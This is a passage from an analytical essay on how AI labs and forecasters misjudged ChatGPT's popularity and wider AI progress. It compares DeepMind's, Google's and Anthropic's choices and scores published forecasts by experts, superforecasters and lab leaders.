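The testers' reactions are also evidence against familiarity as the main explanation. If it were, people from outside the lab should have been much more impressed than the staff, but only a handful of enthusiasts were. The comparison isn't clean, because those testers may have heard about language models from their friends at OpenAI for years. Still, familiarity probably does more to explain why staff found ChatGPT dull than why they underestimated its audience. Schulman had worked on the chatbot for months,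 so it should have felt as familiar to him as to anyone, yet he was one of the optimists.

### Could anyone have forecast it?

The makers' mistake is also excusable because the number of people who adopt a free product in its first week depends heavily on how many others each user tells. Suppose 1,000 people sign up on the first day, and each new user brings in two more the next day. After five days there will be 31,000 users, in the middle of the Slack guesses. If each new user brings in five more instead, there will be 781,000. These numbers are invented and real growth is messier, but they show how underestimating sharing by a factor of 2.5 could lead someone to underestimate the audience by a factor of 25.

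A guess of 30,000 users wasn't necessarily foolish. Most research demos never reach a million, and a sensible forecaster would have put most of the probability far below that. The worse mistake was dismissing a million as wildly optimistic, when it was unlikely but nobody involved could rule it out. A forecast of "probably 30,000, with a 5% chance of a million" would have given someone a reason to order more servers or plan a waiting list.

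Difficulty alone doesn't explain why nearly everyone underestimated ChatGPT's popularity. David Silver had also underestimated the audience for AlphaGo's match in Seoul, by his own account even more badly, which might suggest that researchers habitually underrate public interest in their work. But survivorship bias applies here too, since makers give fewer anniversary interviews about launches that disappointed them. Brockman's private hopes for the robot hand and the Dota bot were too high, and they became public only because of a lawsuit.

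Even after seeing ChatGPT's first results, OpenAI underestimated how fast the business would grow. In January 2023, when ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users, Kahn saw company documents that projected revenue of $200 million for that year and a little over $1 billion for 2024. Start-ups usually overestimate revenue when they show such projections to investors. By the end of 2024, The Verge was describing ChatGPT as a $4 billion business.

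## Why did other labs with similar knowledge expect less or act later?

Other labs were also in a position to make ChatGPT. Google had invented the transformer and had a capable chatbot by 2020. DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, had far more money and hardware than OpenAI. Anthropic had trained an assistant by the spring of 2022. People at these labs did not reach similar conclusions, so seeing early results was not enough to produce foresight. DeepMind's leader thought until 2020 that language models were probably a dead end. Some of Google's researchers predicted a revolution, but their managers wouldn't release the chatbot. Anthropic kept its assistant for research.

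### DeepMind's doubts about language

DeepMind's doubts about language went back to its founding in 2010. According to *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, the company's business plan called the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken. In a podcast transcript published by UX Magazine, Mallaby says that Hassabis saw GPT-1, released in 2018, and GPT-2 as "kind of a dead end", but changed his mind in 2020 because GPT-3's answers no longer looked like regurgitation.

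The business plan is a document with a known date, but the account of 2018 to 2020 is a second-hand recollection. The Chip Letter's reviewer suspects in *The Infinity Man* that Mallaby grew a little too close to Hassabis over many interviews. If so, the account is more credible, because a friendly biographer has no reason to invent such a large mistake.

Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for having doubted language models. One was the grounding problem: a system that learns only from words may connect "legs" to other words but not to actual legs. He thought someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, or how heavy it feels in the hand. So he believed a machine would have to act in the world, through a robot's body or in a simulation.

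His other reason was that human behaviour seemed too varied for any collection of text to cover. He says that five or ten years earlier he might have guessed that describing it would take 10⁵⁰ bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at about 10¹³, because the internet's roughly 14 trillion words seem to capture most of them. The two figures are in different units, but at around ten bits per word the internet holds about 10¹⁴ bits, so his guess was too high by a factor of about 10³⁶. He apparently never wrote the guess down at the time, so it is a reconstruction, like the answers of the students who made no forecast before Nixon's trips.

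Hassabis's explanation of what he got wrong about grounding also doesn't quite fit the dates. In *The Infinity Machine* he says that language models learn to be grounded from the people who test them and give feedback. But GPT-3, the model that changed his mind, had no such training in 2020. Mallaby gives another explanation in the podcast that fits the dates better. He says the people who write on the internet live in the physical world, so their text already contains a good deal about gravity and falling over. GPT-3's training text was roughly 2% of the 14 trillion words Hassabis mentions, and that was enough to persuade him.

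### Why games looked more promising

Hassabis had designed video games as a teenager and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that neuroscience gave AI researchers "directional clues" in the earlier days, such as reinforcement learning. AlphaGo seemed to confirm the approach. DeepMind then moved on to StarCraft II, a video game that is closer to real life than Go because players see only part of the map and make decisions continuously instead of taking turns.

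Around 2017 the lab also built Gaia, a simulation of nature. Mallaby says in the podcast that DeepMind's researchers thought intelligence might need the irregularity of nature to develop. Every bush is different, while games and buildings are full of flat floors and identical chairs. The researchers planned to cover a wall of their new London office with a screen showing Gaia. But the computers of the time weren't fast enough, and an agent could make ten million attempts without learning to pick an apple.

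Suppose that reaching the apple takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, so its chance of earning even one reward in ten million attempts would be about 1 in 100,000. Without a reward, it has nothing to learn from. A language model, however bad it is, gets feedback on every token it tries to predict.

Their emails to Musk show that OpenAI's leaders were making much the same bet in 2017, so DeepMind's foresight that year wasn't unusually poor. The two labs diverged over the next two years, when OpenAI had Alec Radford's language models to enlarge and DeepMind had nothing comparable. GPT-2 and Baidu's work on scaling were both public by early 2019, so DeepMind's researchers could read about them, but Hassabis's theory of intelligence gave him a reason to discount them.

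DeepMind announced its large language model Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Fortune (2021) reported that the lab had until then done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu or the rest of Google. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), DeepMind's announcement, described language and its role in demonstrating intelligence as "a fundamental part of being human", which was very different from the business plan. DeepMind must have changed course well before the announcement, since a model of that size takes many months to plan, train and test.

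DeepMind therefore mainly failed to foresee what was feasible, because Hassabis didn't think text alone could teach a machine so much. He may still be right that it can't teach everything. Mallaby thinks simulations are becoming important again for training robots, which are expensive to break. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Dan Shipper, the head of an AI subscription service, said Hassabis considers other research directions, such as models of the physical world, more important to his long-term goal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

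### Did rivals lack conviction?

Within months of GPT-3's release, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's rivals could have built it but didn't believe that a simple network becomes intelligent if it is made large enough and trained on enough varied data. He wrote of DeepMind and Google Brain, the Google research group behind much of the transformer work, that "they have the hardware, they have the budgets, they have the people".

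Gwern thought DeepMind held a weaker version of this belief. In his view, its researchers expected to rebuild the brain piece by piece, inventing an algorithm for each piece and only then scaling up. He thought they would spend heavily once something clearly worked, as AlphaZero did, but wouldn't risk the company on a single idea. His account fits later descriptions by people familiar with DeepMind's early years of a ten-year plan to build an agent with the thinking power of a rodent. Gwern considered Google Brain too practical, and interested in huge models mainly when they might improve a product such as Google Translate.

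The argument that other labs didn't build a model like GPT-3 because they didn't believe in it is circular if the only evidence for their lack of belief is that they didn't build one. For DeepMind, Hassabis's later account to Mallaby is separate evidence that the belief was missing.

The figures on compute also support Gwern's view. GPT-3's training took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that had learned without human games by 2017. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, which Google could have paid many times over.

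A rich lab can still be short of compute for any one project, because its teams compete for it. OpenAI gave more than half of its compute to GPT-3, while DeepMind divided its compute among StarCraft, protein folding and many other projects. Gwern cites a podcast interview in which Sam Altman said that having less compute than its rivals kept OpenAI "small and focused". This explanation is largely compatible with Gwern's, because a lab's leaders decide which team gets the chips, and they would only take them from protein folding if they expected a great deal from language.

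Gwern's own essay contains a better objection to his thesis. He points out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's methods, so it had little to lose if scaling failed. A small lab in that position might sensibly bet on scaling at a 30% chance of success, while a large lab with several promising projects might not, even if its leaders thought the chance was just as high. OpenAI may therefore have bet on scaling partly because its alternatives were worse, and not only because it was more convinced. Dario Amodei remembers scaling as "a 50/50 thing" in 2019, which suggests that OpenAI was not fully convinced.

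The evidence available before GPT-3 was also less clear than it looks now. Gwern, who followed the subject closely, had thought that results from several large models, including Google's, showed the gains starting to shrink. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and was surprised by both GPT-3's size and how well it did.

Gwern was too pessimistic about how long the disbelief would last. He wrote that competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money could fix, and that few organisations were likely to change their approach. Five months after the GPT-3 paper, this looked right. Apart from designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, no other model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, far fewer than GPT-3 had. But by December 2021 all the companies on *Fortune*'s list had built very large language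 models, and Gopher was bigger than GPT-3. Gwern has since added a note to the essay, answering "Roughly, yes" to his own question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. Competitors did lack conviction, but GPT-3's public demonstration changed much of that within about a year and a half.

### Google's chatbot and Shazeer's memo

Google Brain fits the theory less well, because at least two people there had plenty of conviction. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who had dreamed since childhood of a computer that could hold a conversation, started a chatbot as a side project that became Meena. By the time Google published a paper on it in 2020, Meena had learned from 40 billion words of public social-media conversations, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The Meena researchers found that the better a version predicted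 text, the more human its conversation seemed to raters. This linked the loss to something users might care about, which the scaling laws alone didn't do.

Noam Shazeer, from the transformer team, joined the project, and the researchers gave the chatbot, Meena, more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer also wrote an internal memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on people familiar with the memo. He must have written it before he left Google in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

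If the summary is accurate, this is probably the boldest forecast of commercial significance by any insider in the five cases. It also makes Łukasz Kaiser's memory of the 2017 pitch to executives more believable. The forecast is hard to score because the summary gives no deadline. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in almost $283 billion in 2022, so even one trillion dollars would be more than three years of revenue at that rate. Chatbots have since drawn an enormous audience, but they haven't replaced Google's search engine.

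Fox Business reports that Google executives repeatedly refused to release the company's chatbot to the public. The team first asked to release Meena in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, says the leadership refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer then tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives did not approve a public demo.

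In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did show LaMDA on stage, in two prerecorded conversations where it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. He later asked the two men to stay at Google, but didn't promise to release their chatbot. They left anyway and founded Character, whose chatbots play figures such as Socrates.

They took a large risk by giving up senior positions at Google, which shows that they meant what they had said about chatbots. Shazeer had foreseen that people would want to talk to a chatbot, and Character had more than 20 million monthly users by 2024. But most chatbot users chose another company's product, and Character struggled to pay for its computing. Google then spent $2.7 billion on a deal that licensed Character's technology and brought both founders back. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that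 Shazeer left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI.

### What held Google's managers back?

The managers had some reason to discount the memo. Google had been trying to build chatbots since 2013, when it hired the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He worked on several, including Danielle, which was based on a novel. Shazeer had already failed once to build AI with human-level intelligence. But Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had said in 2015 that if anyone in the world was likely to do it, it would be Shazeer.

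Fear of embarrassment seems to have mattered most. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade names public relations and the memory of Tay as the main obstacles to release. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but, according to the engineer Blake Lemoine, dropped the idea after his claim that the program was sentient began causing controversy inside the company.

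The managers also had reason to worry about harm, because tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use, and that the company had to be more careful than a start-up.

The evidence on search revenue is more ambiguous. Current and former employees told reporters that executives worried a public demo could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising. The executives may have feared that a scandal would drive users away, or that a chatbot would answer questions without showing ads. If they feared the second, they must have taken part of Shazeer's forecast seriously. But Google was testing search products with generated answers from early 2022, so it wasn't simply holding the technology back. A shortage of chips doesn't feature in these accounts.

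ChatGPT's release offers a rough test of these explanations. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later, and said that it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Fortune (2023) quotes a Google spokesperson still saying that the company was testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe", in the same week that the press learned of a memo telling one team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Bard drew partly on LaMDA's technology, and programs of this kind still made things up. The main change was that Google now had more to lose by waiting. So the safety standard was probably sincere, but managers weighed it against other concerns, and before November 2022 they had little reason to release a chatbot sooner.

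A decision to wait therefore implies a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a chatbot early would do $5 billion of damage on average, and that losing the lead to a rival would cost $100 billion. Waiting then makes sense only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. Google's managers must have thought either that no rival would take the lead soon or that coming second would cost little. In an email to staff in February 2023, Pichai wrote that some of Google's most successful products hadn't been first to market. He may have believed this all along, but he wrote it after ChatGPT's release, when there wasn't much else he could say.

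Mallaby interprets Google's behavior more kindly. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026), he suggests that Google escaped the innovator's dilemma, in which a company neglects a new technology because it threatens the old business, by keeping DeepMind in reserve for a fightback. This may describe what happened after 2022, but it can hardly have been the plan for chatbots, since DeepMind had only recently taken up language models. Google's researchers foresaw a great deal, but its managers decided not to act, partly because they misjudged how much time they had.

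### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the two labs started from much the same knowledge. Anthropic's researchers set out their plan for a general assistant in December 2021. In April 2022, they published a paper on one they had trained with human feedback, using models of up to 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it was cautious even about demonstrating them. It began to offer Claude more widely that month, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

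Anthropic chose not to act, which was expensive for a start-up that needed investors. Its stated worry that a demonstration might speed up the field also implies that it expected people to notice one. But Anthropic gave this explanation more than three months after ChatGPT had shown what a demonstration could do, and hindsight may have made it clearer. More ordinary reasons may also have played a part. The company was little more than a year old, and serving the public takes many chips, which even OpenAI ran out of.

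Anthropic doesn't seem to have published any estimate from 2022 of how many people would use Claude, so its decision not to release Claude that year can't show that it foresaw ChatGPT's popularity better than OpenAI did. It did publish its training method, which makes sense if its leaders thought a public chatbot would influence competitors more than a paper would. If so, they were right, because Google's managers changed course only after they saw ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had described its own version of the method in March 2022.

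## Have insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

AlphaGo, the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT are famous because they worked, so they are a small sample biased toward successes. A fairer test is to score forecasts collected in advance. In recent tests of this kind, AI experts have done somewhat better than outside forecasters with strong records, mainly because the experts expected faster progress. But the studies mostly pool lab staff with academics, and the heads of AI companies have rarely made predictions precise enough to score.

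### The Brier score

For yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *n* questions:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a program will pass a certain medical exam this year, and a 20% chance that a robot will learn to fold shirts. The program passes and the robot fails. The squared errors are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. If the robot had succeeded, the squared error for that forecast would have been 0.64.

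### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Of these researchers, 352 replied.

One milestone was a program that could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as the best humans had played. The median forecast was 17.6 years. The researchers answered in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. But according to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000. The researchers were predicting when a program could win with about 2,000 times less practice than AlphaGo, so we can't tell from their answer whether they had foreseen AlphaGo.

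Levermore (2023) checked the milestones six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner, so they judged the overall pace well. They were less good at predicting which milestones would be reached by then. Giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known to choose that figure in advance. Text and code milestones came sooner than the researchers expected, and games and robotics milestones came later.

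Levermore counted only public achievements, but the survey had asked what a well-funded lab could do within a year if it chose to. His count is therefore probably too low, and it omits capabilities that labs had not shown publicly, which insiders would know about.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander gives a reason to think the 2016 researchers were partly lucky. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, and the 2022 group had predicted later dates for all nine. Their median answer for poker was 2027, but an AI had already beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

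Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. In 2016, the researchers predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in seven years, which turned out to be exactly right. In 2022, they predicted it would take another three years, but it took only months.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 122 years. Levermore's figure for the Go question is 8.5 years, half the published one, probably because he used only one of the survey's two ways of asking. Individual researchers also disagreed widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median of 8 years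 for translation as good as a bilingual amateur's, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows that among 26 of the respondents, estimates of when the chance would reach 50% ranged from 2 to 40 years.

### Experts against superforecasters

A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a direct comparison between experts in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events but often no special knowledge of the subject. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

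| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four AI questions are treated as yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities give a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The experts were less wrong, but all four results were surprisingly good, so these questions favor anyone who expects a lot of AI. Across all the resolved questions, including those on weapons and climate, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a simple rule that extended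 the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also from the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part, but the median expert had expected it to take five years. When experts and superforecasters on the panel disagree, the experts usually predict more progress.

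### Todd's ranking

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

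Todd compared each forecast with the latest figure. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought AI would take until the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

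The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted such a breakthrough, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but a single prediction is little evidence of forecasting skill without a list of his others.

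Todd acknowledges his own mistakes. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He erred partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge, but it led him to underestimate progress when the new trend continued.

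The ranking has several weaknesses. Todd grades his own forecasts, which he calls rushed, along with other people's. He also has to compare survey answers, which give a number for a fixed question, with leaders' public remarks, for which the leaders chose the subject and wording. The outcomes aren't independent, either. When models improve faster than expected, maths scores, programming scores and revenue all rise together, so a dozen underestimates may reflect little more than one mistake. A group that was always bullish would do well over these 18 months regardless of what it knew. Todd says that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far.

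Some outsiders did much better than his summary might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people whom the website AI Digest had recruited, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. So they expected more from 2025 than Todd, writing months later, expected from 2026. Their forecast was slightly too high on a bug-fixing test (88% against 80.9%) and much too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to reach a combined revenue of only $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

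### Experts who aren't insiders

Most of the experts in these studies weren't insiders, so the results don't show that insiders forecast better than outsiders. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some doing both. Only 42 people answered the Go question, so perhaps nine of them were in industry, which is too few to reliably estimate what lab staff expected. Even those nine may not have worked at leading labs, since many companies that employ machine-learning researchers have never trained a leading model.

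Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected machines to outdo people at everything, but where the researcher had gone to university did. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74. If expertise were driving the forecasts, one would expect seniority and citations to matter more than where someone studied.

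Company leaders have the most inside knowledge, but their statements usually lack the probability, deadline and mutually recognisable outcome needed to calculate a Brier score. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that some of the company's wording ("we expect") suggests a probability above 50%, while other statements ("could") suggest perhaps 25%. If the prediction fails, a 60% forecast will score 0.36 and a 25% forecast 0.06 (lower is better), so the company's score depends on which statement is used.

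Sometimes the outcome being forecast also changes after the forecast is made. According to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, a critical and rather thin account, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in six months. When the six months were up, he said this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. His forecast was wrong if he meant all the world's code, but may have been right if he meant only Anthropic's. A lab leader can see how the lab's engineers work, and may too readily assume that everyone else will be working that way in a few months.

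### Private knowledge or steady optimism?

Lab leaders have information that should help with short-term forecasts, since predicting the next six months partly means describing models that already exist. This advantage should fade for forecasts that reach beyond the models already in training.

The leaders' errors look more like optimism than good private information. Good private information should produce misses in both directions, but by Todd's account their dates are mostly too early, by a factor of up to three. OpenAI's leaders were also too early in 2017, when most of the advances they predicted took two to five times as long as they had said. Perhaps the leaders have become better forecasters since then, or perhaps AI progress has sped up enough to match their predictions. If someone always predicts that things will take half as long as they would at the current pace, every prediction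 will be wrong by a factor of two while that pace holds. If progress then doubles in speed, all the new predictions will come true, even though the person is no better at forecasting.

In the 2022 tournament, experts expected more of new technology than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram but which was still $7.50.

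People without access to a lab's results have also matched the leaders by being optimistic and careful. A small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Two of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. At 75%, something they had expected in a year would take 16 months. That is about as accurate as the leaders' record in Todd's account, and it errs in the same direction.

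In a 2022 comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote that starting the job had shortened his forecasts, but "mostly it wasn't the stuff I learned on the job". He said he had sat down and thought the question through again. He might still have drawn on inside knowledge, since this is his own account of his reasoning, but he wrote it before ChatGPT and had no obvious motive for playing down his access.

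Careful public forecasting hasn't always produced steady predictions, however. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a fairly undemanding version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, gradually rose by about 15 years, and then fell sharply in April 2022, when Google published results from a larger language model. ChatGPT barely changed it. The forecasters had learned the main lesson from Google's public paper seven months earlier, but some of them admitted that the paper only confirmed what earlier scaling results had implied.

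Private knowledge probably helps company leaders forecast the next few months, while optimism explains most of their success in longer-range forecasts. A slowdown would be the best test, because leaders who relied on what they saw in the lab would soon start giving later dates, while habitual optimists would keep predicting advances within six months.
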